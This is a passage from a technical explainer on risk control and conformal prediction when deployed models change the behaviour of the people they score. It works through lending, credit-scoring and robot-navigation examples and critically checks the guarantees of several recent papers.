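"Never passing the limit" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below α at every threshold deployed. The share of bad loans in a given year can still exceed α by chance. With 500 applicants and a true risk of 0.14, the observed share would be above 0.15 in roughly a quarter of years.

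### How close to the limit the lender ends

A procedure that never left the safe start would also satisfy this guarantee, so Li and colleagues add a lower bound on the final risk:

R(λ_T) ≥ α − Δα, where Δα = 2τΔλ + 2u.

The procedure stops after a move of at most Δλ. For that move, the lender left a margin of u for sampling error and up to τΔλ for the response, and both may have been unnecessary. The sample may also have overstated the risk by up to u, and the response may have lowered the risk by up to γΔλ. These four amounts add up to at most Δα.

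This works only if the lender has used up its margin, so that the left side of the test equals α at the chosen threshold. If the risk would stay under the limit even with everybody approved, the lender doesn't use up its margin and ends up approving everybody, possibly at a risk far below α.

The user chooses Δα in advance, and the procedure works out Δλ and the number of rounds N, which depend on each other. Every move except the last is larger than Δλ, so N must be at least the range of thresholds divided by Δλ. A smaller Δλ allows more rounds, which widens u and leaves less of Δα for Δλ. The procedure looks for the smallest N that satisfies both conditions. If there is none, it returns the safe starting threshold without trying any others.

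The lender must fix u before the first deployment, when most of the data it will need don't exist yet. Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use for this because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but it assumes the worst possible variance. Li and colleagues show how to get a tighter bound by using the risk limit α. A threshold can pass the test only if its average loss is below α, and for α below ½ the variance of such a loss is at most α(1 − α). They apply this variance limit to an empirical Bernstein bound, a bound based on the binomial distribution, and the normal approximation, which they use in their experiments.

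Suppose our lender draws 2,000 labelled cases per round, accepts a failure probability of 10%, and wants to finish within 0.064 of its limit. Under the normal approximation, it must plan for about 180 rounds, which gives u ≈ 0.028 and Δλ ≈ 0.0044. If every sample matched the population exactly, the lender would stop after seven moves and 14,000 labelled cases, at a cutoff of 0.392 and a risk of 0.121. Allowing for sampling error accounts for most of the gap between 0.392 and 0.448. Halving u takes about four times as many cases per round.

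Ending near the limit isn't always desirable. If this lender earned 0.3 per loan and lost 1 per default, as in the first example, its best cutoff would be 0.20, where it started. It would earn 0.045 per applicant at that cutoff and only 0.014 at 0.448. The procedure suits a lender that wants to approve as many people as its limit allows, perhaps because it has a public mandate or because a human reviewer must otherwise read each file. For a lender that wants to maximise earnings, the limit only restricts which cutoffs it can consider.

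### Choosing the safety parameter

A larger τ protects against a stronger response but makes every move smaller. The next table shows results for the same lender, again without sampling error, if it aims to finish within Δα = 0.02 of its limit.

| τ | Moves | Final cutoff | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.474 | 0.164 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.448 | just under 0.150 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.440 | 0.146 |
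| 2 | 11 | 0.437 | 0.144 |

With τ = 0.55, the lender reaches its limit almost at once. This is safe here, even though γ is 1, because the risk never rises faster than 0.548 per unit of cutoff before it reaches 0.15. When τ nearly matches the local slope, the procedure is almost the same as Newton's method for solving R(λ) = α. Close to the limit, each round multiplies the remaining gap by about 1 − 0.55/τ, which is 0.45 for τ = 1 and 0.73 for τ = 2. If a round takes a year, being overcautious by a factor of two delays this lender by six years.

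With τ = 0.3, the second move loosens the cutoff too far, to 0.474. The data collected there show a risk of 0.164, so the lender can see that it has broken its limit. But the procedure can only loosen the cutoff, and no looser one passes the test, so it stays at 0.474 and returns that as its answer. A sensible lender would go back to the previous cutoff of 0.414, where it had measured a risk of 0.132. A rule for stepping back would be easy to add, but it would only limit how long a violation lasts and couldn't undo it.

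Using too large a value of τ therefore takes more time and leads to somewhat fewer approvals, while using too small a value can void the guarantee. Learning γ from data is harder, and a later section discusses how a lender might do it.

### The credit-scoring experiment

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 became seriously delinquent. They trained a logistic classifier to predict delinquency, using 1,500 borrowers from each group. The simulated lender automatically accepts applications with a low enough predicted risk and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Its loss is 1 for each delinquent borrower it accepts automatically. Applicants respond like those in the lending example, except that they lower their predicted risk by 0.3.

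In the full dataset, accepting everyone would give a risk of only about 0.06. The researchers therefore drew a roughly balanced sample, in which 43.2% of borrowers were delinquent. They set α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082 and δ = 0.1, and used n = 2,000 calibration cases and the upper limit on γ calculated earlier, 1.38.

They then ran the procedure many times (1,000 times for τ = 1), each with a different random split into calibration and validation cases. At τ = 1, the risk on the validation cases stayed under control throughout, both just after each change to the threshold and after applicants had responded. For τ = 1 and τ = 2, almost no run finished outside the guaranteed range of 0.218 to 0.3, though the guarantee allowed one in ten to do so. The final risk also stayed under control at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, well below the 1.38 that the theorem requires.

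With a limit of 0.3, the lender in this sample can automatically accept about 69% of all delinquent borrowers, which no real lender would tolerate. This doesn't invalidate the test, but it means the procedure was tested at a limit where mistakes are common and so easy to measure.

The researchers give three reasons why so few runs failed. The procedure has to protect every round against an unknown risk function, a single γ has to hold for all thresholds, and the confidence width has to allow for the worst variance the data might have. Based on their formulas, sampling error seems to matter most in this experiment. At τ = 1.38, the procedure has to allow for about 400 rounds, and 2u takes up about 0.075 of the total Δα of 0.082, leaving only 0.007 for the applicants' response. With Hoeffding's inequality in place of the normal approximation, the smallest achievable Δα would be about 0.10,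 so a lender that set Δα to 0.082 would never leave its safe starting threshold.

The normal approximation makes the guarantee approximate, and here it has to be accurate for events with a probability of 1 in 4,000 per round. With 2,000 cases and a risk near 0.3, the error should be small. The sampling may matter more. The theorem assumes a new random sample in each round, but each run appears to use one set of 2,000 people in all its rounds, with their scores shifted to match each new threshold. If that set contains unusually few delinquent borrowers, the error repeats in every round and later rounds can't correct it. The very low failure rate suggests that this did little harm, at least with 2,000 cases.

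A formula in the preprint of this paper, which Li and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, seems to be reversed. According to the text, the lender accepts an application when an indicator equals 0, but the formula sets the indicator to 0 for applicants with a high predicted risk. If the formula were right, the lender would automatically accept its worst applicants, and its loss would rise as the threshold got stricter, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Swapping 0 and 1 in the indicator fixes both problems and agrees with the rest of the experiment, so this looks like a notation error that doesn't affect the results.

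### Limiting the worst losses

An average can hide a small number of very large losses. The procedure therefore also works for risk measures that put more weight on bad outcomes. Let Q(p) be the loss at percentile p, so that Q(0.9) is a loss that 90% of cases don't exceed. The measures have the form

R_ψ = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) Q(p) dp,

where the weights ψ(p) are never negative and average 1. Equal weights give the ordinary risk. A weight of 10 on the top tenth and 0 elsewhere gives the average of the worst 10% of losses, which people in finance call the conditional value at risk.

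The safety parameter must be ten times as large when the risk is the average loss over the worst tenth of applicants instead of over all of them. Suppose 5% of applicants cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. The average loss is 0.05, and the average over the worst tenth is 0.5. If another 1% of applicants cause a loss of 1, the average loss rises by 0.01, but the average over the worst tenth rises by 0.1, because the same extra losses are averaged over a tenth as many people.

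In the general case, when the data change and the rule stays fixed, R_ψ changes by at most the largest weight, 10, times the average gap between the old and new percentiles. That average gap is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two loss distributions, which is at most γ per unit of change in the threshold. R_ψ therefore changes by at most 10γ per unit, and the rest of the safety argument holds with τ ≥ 10γ.

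If the lender can make the stronger assumption of a bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance between the loss distributions, this factor falls from 10 to √10, or about 3.2. Controlling a single percentile of the loss, such as the 90th, requires the strongest assumption, that no percentile moves by more than γ per unit of threshold. A yes/no loss violates this assumption whenever the share of bad loans changes, because some percentile then jumps between 0 and 1.

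Tail measures also add no information when the loss is yes/no. If at most 10% of applicants cause a loss, the average loss over the worst tenth is ten times the ordinary risk, and if more do, it is always 1. In their second experiment, Li and colleagues therefore gave each delinquency a random cost, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used the unbalanced data, for which the theorem requires a τ of at least 2.05. They set α = 0.25 and Δα = 0.12 and raised the calibration sample to 10,000 cases.

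Every run finished within the promised bounds of 0.13 and 0.25, which the researchers call "somewhat generous". The range is wide for this problem, since the average loss in the worst tenth would be only 0.32 even if the lender accepted everybody. In that case, 6.4% of borrowers would cause an average loss of 0.5 each. The lender can accept about 78% of delinquent borrowers at the 0.25 limit, compared with about 41% at 0.13.

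Most of the width again comes from sampling error. The factor of 10 multiplies the standard error as well as the response, and more than nine in ten cases in the sample have no loss, so they provide little information about the tail. With 2,000 cases, as in the first experiment, the confidence width would have been more than twice as large. The calculation of this width also used the true delinquency rate and the fact that costs were uniform. A real lender would usually have a fair idea of its delinquency rate, but it would find it much harder to know the distribution of its largest losses, which this risk measure depends on.

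### What the procedure requires of a lender

The loss has to fall as the threshold gets stricter. The number of bad loans does this on any fixed data, because a stricter cutoff approves a subset of the same people. Net earnings may not improve, since a stricter cutoff also turns away profitable borrowers. If the limit applied to net earnings, a lender could pass the test at a loose cutoff by chance while failing it at a stricter one, and the argument about λ* would no longer work. So the limit has to apply to something like bad loans, with income handled separately. The *performative* risk needn't rise steadily as the cutoff loosens. If it rises to the limit and later falls again, the procedure is still safe, but it will stop at the first peak and never reach the looser cutoffs beyond.

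The theorem assumes that the loss has no jumps as the threshold changes, which is why the narrow ramp described earlier is needed. The researchers note that the theory extends to losses with jumps. This seems right for safety, because a jump can only make the lender stop earlier. The lower bound, however, can fail. Suppose a large group of applicants all score 0.35, whatever the cutoff, and accepting them would raise the risk from 0.10 to 0.18. With a limit of 0.15, the lender has to stop just short of 0.35, and no amount of data will bring the risk within 0.02 of the limit.

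The starting threshold must already keep the risk within the limit α, because the procedure never tightens the threshold. The theorem assumes a start with no loss, but the proof works for any start whose risk is at most α. In the lending example, even a cutoff of 0 has a risk of 0.005, because applicants with true scores up to 0.1 can report 0 and get a loan. The simulated applicants in the credit experiment can do the same at its starting threshold. This is harmless when α is 0.15 or 0.3, but a lender with a very low limit would need to start by rejecting every applicant, whatever they report.

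**Every round needs new labelled cases.** A lender that approves nobody gets no repayment data, so the safest starting point is also the least informative. In the credit experiment's setting, human reviewers could approve some of the flagged applications, which would supply some of the missing outcomes. Missing outcomes are less of a problem than usual in the lending example, because only the first move, from 0.200 to 0.304, depends on people the lender had turned down. Stopping at 0.300 would avoid even that. If applicants reported honestly, the records would have gaps at every move.

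Each sample has to come from applicants who have finished responding to the current threshold. If applicants were one round behind, the lender would always see people who were still responding to its previous threshold. Its first move would be the same, but the next three would be to 0.381, 0.436 and 0.470. At 0.470 the risk is 0.163 once applicants catch up, even though τ was large enough and the lender had unlimited data. Waiting longer between moves would solve this, but a lender already has to wait months or years to see whether its loans perform. A longer wait also gives the economy more time to change, and a recession between two rounds can push the risk over the limit even if the lender doesn't change its threshold.

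The procedure also can't improve the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting a threshold may achieve less than retraining the model, and that the procedure sometimes ends at the safe threshold it started from. A lender with a weak model may then be able to meet the limit only by approving very few people.

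## Does a coverage guarantee survive until the system settles?

A lender may want a prediction for each applicant that accurately shows how uncertain it is. Split conformal prediction does this by producing a prediction set, the list of outcomes that remain plausible for one case. Coverage is the share of cases whose true outcome is in the set, and it could fall every time the lender retrains and its applicants change.

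### A prediction set for one applicant

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a probability of default. The nonconformity score of an outcome is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so less probable outcomes have higher scores. The lender has 19 past borrowers with known outcomes and wants 90% coverage. It calculates the score of each borrower's actual outcome and takes the 18th smallest, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that score is 0.70, the prediction set for a new applicant contains every outcome that scores 0.70 or less.

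For an applicant with a predicted default risk of 10%, "repays" scores 0.10 and "defaults" scores 0.90, so the set contains only "repays". At a predicted risk of 40%, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and the set contains both outcomes. A full set, which contains every possible outcome, always includes the true one but doesn't help predict which it will be.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 19 borrowers, their score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the probability that it's among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce more full sets.

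### Coverage after each retraining

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for coverage on the data that a performatively stable model produces. Their transfer theorem covers a lender that retrains for a while, deploys the result, and then calibrates on new data from the deployed model. If that model is within distance d of the stable one, and L is the total-variation sensitivity, coverage on the stable model's data is at least

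1 − α − Ld.

The calibration cases come from the deployed model's population, so coverage there is at least 1 − α. For any fixed calibration sample, switching to the stable model's population lowers the probability that the set contains the true outcome by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is at most Ld. Averaging over calibration samples gives the theorem. With L = 0.2, a lender that stops at a cutoff of 0.55 when the stable one is 0.50 loses at most one percentage point of coverage, which leaves at least 89%.

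The theorem assumes that L is below 1, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. A lender that keeps its cutoff at 0.55 doesn't need the theorem, because its applicants are the ones that cutoff produces, and coverage for them is 90% whatever L is. The penalty applies only when the population changes but the calibration data stay the same.

That happens after every retraining, because the lender has to wait to see how its new loans perform. Until then it can calibrate only on held-out cases from the previous year, and the same argument bounds the loss by L times the size of the last move. For the lender in the first example, with L = 0.2 and moves of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375, coverage while waiting is at least 87%, then 88.5%, then 89.25%, and each new batch of outcomes brings it back to 90%. (Weighted conformal methods, such as those in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*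 (2024), reweight the old cases instead.)

For the lender whose applicants respond more strongly, L is 0.5, and guaranteed coverage drops to 52.5% each time the lender switches between a cutoff of 0.75 and approving nobody. But once it has recalibrated, this lender too has 90% coverage, so a lender needs recent outcomes to maintain coverage, whether or not its model has settled.

### When the loan itself changes the outcome

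In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, applicants keep the same scores, but getting a loan changes their probability of default by t. Moving the cutoff therefore changes this probability only for applicants whose loan decision changes. If the density of scores is at most B, the share of such applicants is at most B times the distance the cutoff moves, so L = |t| × B.

Suppose a loan adds 15 percentage points to an applicant's chance of defaulting on any debt. The outcome has to be one that rejected applicants can also have, which is why it covers any debt. If scores are spread evenly, moving the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.45 changes the decision for 5% of applicants and the outcome for 0.75%, so L is 0.15. If applicants are four times as dense near the cutoff, L is 0.6, and if they are eight times as dense, L is 1.2.

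### Two populations that no sample can tell apart

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee both coverage at the stable model and informative sets for every population whose L is 1 or more. Their proof uses applicants with no distinguishing features, so the model is a single predicted default rate θ. Retraining under squared error replaces θ with the actual default rate.

In one population, the actual default rate is above the prediction by a small amount h, up to a ceiling of 1 − h. In the other, it is below the prediction by h, down to a floor of h. Both have L = 1. The stable prediction is 1 − h in the first population, where nearly everyone defaults, and h in the second, where hardly anyone does. A 90% prediction set at the stable point must therefore include "defaults" in the first population and "repays" in the second, so only the full set works for both.

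At any given prediction, though, the two default rates differ by at most 2h. If h is 0.0001 and the lender sees 1,000 cases, one can pair possible runs in the two populations so that at least 80% of the pairs have identical records. No analysis of identical records can reveal which population produced them. With more data, a smaller h makes the populations just as hard to tell apart.

This is a worst-case result, and the worst case changes with the sample size. For any fixed h, a lender that kept retraining for long enough could find the answer. With h = 0.01, retraining would raise the prediction in the first population by one percentage point per round until it reached 99%. L can also be large for harmless reasons, such as applicants changing details that have nothing to do with repayment. A lender that measures L = 1.2 therefore knows only that it has no guarantee over all such populations,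 and useful prediction sets may still be possible for its own.

### The sample cost below 1

When L is below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro give a lower bound on how far coverage can fall short of its target. For informative methods with n cases in total, the worst-case shortfall is at least of order

1/((1 − L)√n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Keeping the shortfall fixed then requires a sample proportional to 1/(1 − L)², which they call the price of performativity. Relative to a population that doesn't respond, L = 0.5 needs about 4 times the data and L = 0.9 about 100 times.

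The factor comes from feedback. Suppose the repayment rate is a + Lθ, where θ is now the predicted repayment rate. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, populations with a = 0.089 and a = 0.091 differ by only 0.2 percentage points at any prediction the lender might deploy, but they settle at repayment rates of 89% and 91%. A set containing only "repays" therefore reaches 90% coverage only in the second population. To tell the two apart, the lender must detect a difference of 0.2 points instead of the 2 points it would face without feedback, which takes a hundred times as many cases.

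This calculation is sound, but the bound on coverage has a problem at L = 0. It gives a shortfall of order 1/√n, whereas split conformal prediction has no shortfall on average at any sample size. The difference comes from the requirement that sets be informative. If only 89% of applicants repay and nothing distinguishes them from those who don't, no informative set has 90% coverage, and the conformal method reaches its target by returning the full set often enough.

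Mahrous and Di Pietro call a method informative if it returns something other than the full set in at least a share τ of cases on average, and they state the bound for every positive τ. But a method could return an empty set 10% of the time and the full set otherwise, regardless of the data. It would qualify as informative for τ = 10% and have exactly 90% coverage in every population. The proof misses such methods because it treats the share as either 0 or 1. It does work for methods that never return the full set, but if half of these indistinguishable applicants default, every such method falls at least 40 points short of 90% coverage, however much data it has.

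So the price of performativity is better understood as the cost of locating the stable model. Even this cost depends on details that L leaves out. In the example with L = 0.9, a lender that knows the slope could deploy a prediction of 100%. About 99% of applicants would then repay, and the rate would vary much less from sample to sample, so it would need about 11 times the data of the no-feedback case instead of 100. (The proof assumes that outcome rates stay well away from 0 and 1, which is impossible here if predictions can take any value between 0 and 1 and L is close to 1. Restricting the predictions would repair it.)

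The effect of an estimation error also depends on the direction of the feedback. For the lender in the first example, a higher cutoff leads retraining to choose a lower one, with a slope of −0.5. Feedback therefore shrinks an error of 0.03 in the lender's estimate of the best response to an error of 0.03/1.5 = 0.02 in the stable cutoff.

### Two ways to reach the stable model

Both of Mahrous and Di Pietro's algorithms divide the n cases equally among rounds of retraining and use the last batch for calibration.

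The model-free version chooses from a finite list of models. In each round it deploys the current model, collects a batch, and picks the model with the lowest loss on that batch. The number of rounds is about log n / log(1/L). With 10,000 cases, that means 14 rounds and batches of 666 at L = 0.5, or 88 rounds and batches of 112 at L = 0.9. Because the batches shrink as L rises, the stated data requirement grows like 1/(1 − L)³, which is a factor of 8 at L = 0.5 and 1,000 at L = 0.9.

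The parametric version fits a vector of parameters under a smooth, strongly convex loss. It discards the early rounds, averages the models from the later ones to reduce sampling noise, then deploys the average and calibrates on a new batch. Its error is of order 1/((1 − ρ)√n), where ρ = Lb/m. Here b is the smoothness constant of the loss and m is its strong convexity constant. When b and m are about equal, this error rate has the same form as the lower bound.

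Both guarantees require each retraining to shrink the model's distance from the stable model by a factor of L or ρ, which the proofs don't establish.

For the model-free version, the proof uses the gap in risk between the stable model and the next best on the list, measured on the stable model's data. If the current model is close enough to the stable one relative to this gap, retraining with unlimited data picks the stable model immediately. The proof gets the factor L from this case, because the remaining distance is zero, which is no more than L times the old distance. For models further away, the proof includes no argument for its claim that the excess risk falls by a constant amount each round.

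The strongly responding lender is a counterexample. Its L is only 0.5, yet it keeps jumping between the same two cutoffs, even if its list contains only multiples of 1/12. Suppose it wants 75% coverage, stops in a round when it approves nobody, and can still learn whether its applicants would have repaid. In that round's population 20% would default, so a set containing only "repays" has 80% coverage. In the population that the stable cutoff produces, 37% would default, so the same set has 63% coverage, however much data the lender collected.

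The parametric version relies on the retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which uses Wasserstein sensitivity, and total-variation sensitivity can't simply replace it. Suppose a bank makes loans of $200,000, loses the whole amount on a default, and predicts its average loss per loan. It gives borrowers more help when it expects larger losses, so the default rate is 30% minus one percentage point for each $1,000 of predicted loss. Per $1,000, L is only 0.01, and under squared error b = m, so ρ is also 0.01. But from a prediction of $21,000, retraining goes to $18,000, $24,000 and $12,000, moving away from the stable prediction of $20,000. Total variation doesn't account for how much each default changes the average loss. The Wasserstein sensitivity does, and its value of 2 correctly indicates that retraining won't settle.

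When any two cases are at most one unit apart, as with a yes/no outcome and fixed features, Wasserstein sensitivity is at most L and the parametric argument works.

L also depends on the units used to measure the distance between models, because it is the change in the data per unit of that distance. If the lender whose applicants respond strongly states its cutoffs in percent, L drops from 0.5 to 0.005, although the applicants behave exactly as before. A threshold at L = 1 therefore can't have a general meaning. The transfer theorem isn't affected, because it uses only the product of L and d, and d grows in proportion as L shrinks.

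The limit of 1 comes from the special populations in the impossibility proof. There the model is a predicted probability and retraining sets it to the actual probability, so L is also the slope of the map from one model to the next. This slope is a ratio of two changes in the model, so it has no units. Perdomo and colleagues' factor εb/m bounds the same slope for more general losses. A lender that wants to know whether it's near the limit should estimate how much its model changes at each retraining relative to the previous change, because L alone isn't enough to determine this.

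### What the experiments measured

Most of Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ and standard deviation 1. The slope L is both the Wasserstein sensitivity and the retraining factor, while the total-variation sensitivity is only about 0.4L. The simulations therefore test the effect of the retraining factor, even though the theorems are about total variation.

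They ran the parametric algorithm for values of L from 0 to 0.7 and found the sample size n* at which the coverage shortfall dropped below 0.02. The fit was

n* ≈ 107/(1 − L)² + 97, with R² = 0.948.

This gives about 204 cases at L = 0, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,286 at L = 0.7. Because of the constant term, the number of cases at L = 0.5 is about 2.6 times the number without feedback, rather than 4 times.

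The fit agrees with the predicted growth in the required sample, but the sample may have to grow mainly because the algorithm divides it among more rounds. At L = 0 the average coverage can't fall short, so the measure presumably counts shortfalls from some calibration samples without offsetting them against excess coverage from others. If the simulation used the number of rounds given in the proof, the fitted n* leaves roughly 25 to 33 cases for calibration at every L from 0.1 to 0.7. With 30 calibration cases, chance alone produces an average shortfall of about 0.02.

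Another simulation deployed models at known distances from the stable one. Coverage stayed above the transfer bound, often by a wide margin. With L = 0.3 and d = 1, the bound guarantees 60% coverage, while a direct calculation for this population gives 84%. The gap is large because the bound must hold for the worst possible event, and a symmetric interval around the prediction is far from the worst.

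At L = 1, the researchers simulated the two populations from the impossibility proof. With 5,000 or more cases, over 99.7% of runs returned the full set. The method kept its coverage but was uninformative, which most users would probably prefer to losing coverage.

The credit experiment used the public "Give Me Some Credit" data with simulated applicants who change their features. With ordinary calibration on data from before the change, coverage fell well below the 90% target as the manipulation grew, while the intervals stayed about as wide as before. The parametric algorithm kept coverage near 90% with wider intervals. Unlike the baseline, it both retrains towards a stable model and calibrates on new data. Calibrating on new data would have been enough to restore coverage for the deployed model. Testing a method that recalibrated without retraining would have shown what the retraining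 adds.

### Preparing for reactions in advance

A lender may not be able to wait for new outcomes. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, calibrate before deployment, using a list of ways people might change their features. For each calibration case, they compute the nonconformity score under every reaction on the list and keep the highest. They take the usual percentile of these worst-case scores. The resulting sets have 90% coverage even if each new person picks the listed reaction that is worst for the model.

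Suppose an applicant will default but has a predicted risk of 30%, so the outcome "defaults" scores 0.70. If the applicant can lower the predicted risk to 20%, the score rises to 0.80, and a threshold of 0.75 would wrongly exclude "defaults" from the prediction set. The strategic method uses 0.80 in the calibration, so it accounts for this change in advance.

| Data (ordinary XGBoost model, best-response reactions) | Strategic method | Standard method | Extra outcomes per set |
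|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 90% | 57% | 1.08 |
| Spam email | 91% | 15% | 1.06 |
| Online shoppers | 89% | 44% | 0.14 |

The table shows coverage against a 90% target when people react as the list assumes. Spam detection has only two possible outcomes, so if the standard sets usually contained one, the strategic sets must nearly always have contained both. A conformal method can maintain coverage even when the model is easy to fool, but it can't make that model useful. First retraining the model on manipulated data reduced the sets' extra size to 0.38 and kept coverage at 90%.

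The method also depends on the list of assumed reactions. If people react in some other way, the guaranteed coverage falls by the average total variation distance between their reaction and the closest one listed. This penalty is severe when reactions involve no randomness. If applicants lower their scores by 0.11 and the list allows for 0.10, the distance is 1 and the guaranteed coverage drops to zero, although the real loss of coverage may be small. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend including some randomness in the assumed reactions. Their analysis also holds outcomes fixed, so it does not apply when receiving a loan changes the chance of default.

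### When the set itself changes behaviour

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's framework, the population responds to the model, not to the size of the prediction sets. If people respond to the sets, coverage for the deployed system is no longer automatic, because each recalibration changes the population again.

A robot that shares a space with other robots predicts where they will go and keeps a safety radius around each predicted position. Conformal prediction sets the radius from past prediction errors. But a larger radius makes the robot take a different path, the others react to that path, and the prediction errors change.

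Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In each round, the robot uses its current radius, collects new trajectories, computes a new radius and adjusts the current one most of the way towards it. They tested this in simulations with a fixed total number of calibration trajectories.

Calibrating only once, which ignores reactions to the deployed rule, can make a system either too cautious or too bold. With two robots and a permitted miss rate of 15%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 0.3%. The robot was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs. Repeated calibration gave a miss rate of 12.35% and raised the success rate to 96.5%. With three robots that all used prediction sets and a limit of 10%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of 40.4%. Repeated calibration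 lowered it to 11.03%, still slightly over the limit, and also retraining the predictor in each round lowered it to 7.1%.

Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. The first limits how far behaviour shifts, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the radius, and the second limits how far the calibrated radius shifts per unit of Wasserstein distance. They argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, which seems optimistic for a percentile. If 91% of errors are 0.1 metres and the rest are 1 metre, the 90th percentile is 0.1 metres. Raising 2% of the errors from 0.1 metres to 1 metre shifts the distribution by only 0.018 metres but raises the percentile by 0.9 metres, fifty times as much.

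The three-robot test also shows that a settled radius can be misleading. The process met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when the researchers ran it longer without retraining the predictor, the sets started to change again. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. Since their safety guarantee applies only at convergence, it provides little assurance for earlier rounds or for a pause that looks like convergence.

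Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guarantee coverage at every update instead. Their method resembles Li and colleagues' threshold procedure, with a safe start and a margin for how others will respond to the next move. If q is the radius that the latest data require and r is the current radius, the next radius r′ must satisfy

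r′ ≥ q + g · |r′ − r|.

Here g bounds how far the others' paths can move per unit change in the radius. Suppose a car keeps a radius of 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, the data show that 1 metre would be enough, and g = 0.25. Solving for r′ gives 1.2 metres, of which 0.2 metres allows for the pedestrian's response to the 0.8 metre reduction.

In a simulated crossing with a 90% coverage target, this rule kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres. A rule that recalibrated every time without the margin had coverage close to zero in the early rounds and recovered only when its radius stopped changing. Both rules recalibrated on new data, so the difference in coverage before the radius settled came from the margin.

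The proof of convergence requires g to be below 1/3, though safety doesn't. The limit comes from rounds in which the radius has to grow. When the radius only shrinks, each update multiplies its distance to the fixed point by at most 2g/(1 + g), apart from sampling error, and this factor is below 1 whenever g is. That may be why a test with quadcopters worked at g = 0.6, with the radius falling from 8 metres to 3.8 and then to about 1. The test is weaker evidence about safety, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear and all four rules compared avoided collisions in every run.

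In the experiments, each update may fail with probability 5%, so the stated guarantees don't rule out at least one failure over 20 updates. Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing the failure probability among the rounds. The theory requires that a small change in the car's plan produce a small change in the pedestrian's path. But a pedestrian may wait for a car at one speed and step out in front of a slightly slower one, in which case no finite g exists.

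## Can a guarantee rest on the system's own behaviour instead of an assumption about the world?

Most of the guarantees so far need a number that describes other people's behaviour, such as how strongly applicants respond to a cutoff or how far a pedestrian's path shifts, and developers rarely know that number. But if a system picks its actions at random with known probabilities, its developer can calculate exactly how a new version's choices would differ from the old version's. Some recent methods base a guarantee on this calculation. They grew out of work on losses that don't always fall as the threshold gets stricter. Li and colleagues' procedure excludes such losses.

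### When a stricter threshold makes the loss worse

Suppose a program splits an AI-written medical answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. One answer has a false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true claims with confidence 0.8 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.6, all three claims remain and the loss is one third. The loss rises to one half at 0.75 and to one at 0.85. It falls to zero only above 0.9, because no claims remain.

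A lender has the same problem if it limits the default rate among the loans it makes rather than bad loans as a share of all applicants. A stricter cutoff also rejects people who would have repaid, so the default rate among the loans it still makes can rise.

Ordinary conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold whose average calibration loss, with one worst-case loss added, is within the limit. Suppose a developer considers 50 thresholds, plus a safest one that never causes a loss. At each of the 50, a case has a loss of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, independently across cases and thresholds, so the true risk is 0.5. With nine calibration cases and a limit of 0.3, a threshold passes if at most two cases have a loss. Each of the 50 has a 9% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The expected loss at the chosen threshold is therefore almost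 0.5.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss. This can't happen if the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, for the same reason as in Li and colleagues' procedure.

One remedy in the paper is to replace each case's loss with the highest loss it has at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can greatly overstate the loss. Suppose each of ten answers has a loss of 1 at one threshold, different for each answer, and 0 at all others. The average loss never exceeds 0.1, but at every threshold looser than those ten, the replaced losses average 1.

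### Searching from the safe end

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) keep the original losses and change the direction of the search. Their rule starts at the safest threshold and loosens it until just before the first failure. It chooses the smallest λ₀ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B]/(n + 1) ≤ α for every λ ≥ λ₀,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i and B is the largest possible loss. In the example with 50 thresholds, this search leaves the safest threshold only if the very next one passes, which has a 9% chance. The expected loss drops from almost 0.5 to 0.045.

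Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that a rule of this kind keeps the risk within the limit as the number of cases goes to infinity. With a finite sample it can fail, as Prinster and colleagues show with an example of three cases. With a limit of 0.4 and a largest possible loss of 0.6, their losses are:

| | Loosest threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Safest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
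| Case A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Two of the three cases serve as calibration data and the third is the new case. A threshold passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 0.6. If A is the new case, every threshold passes, so the search ends at the loosest one. If B is new, the search stops at the middle threshold, and if C is new, at the strict one. The new case's loss is 0.6 each time, one and a half times the limit of 0.4.

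Here the chosen threshold depends heavily on which case happens to be new. Prinster and colleagues therefore add two conditions. Each case's loss must change by at most K per unit of threshold, and replacing one data point must move the chosen threshold by at most η on average. If the cases are exchangeable and the safest threshold keeps every loss within the limit, then

expected loss ≤ α + Kη.

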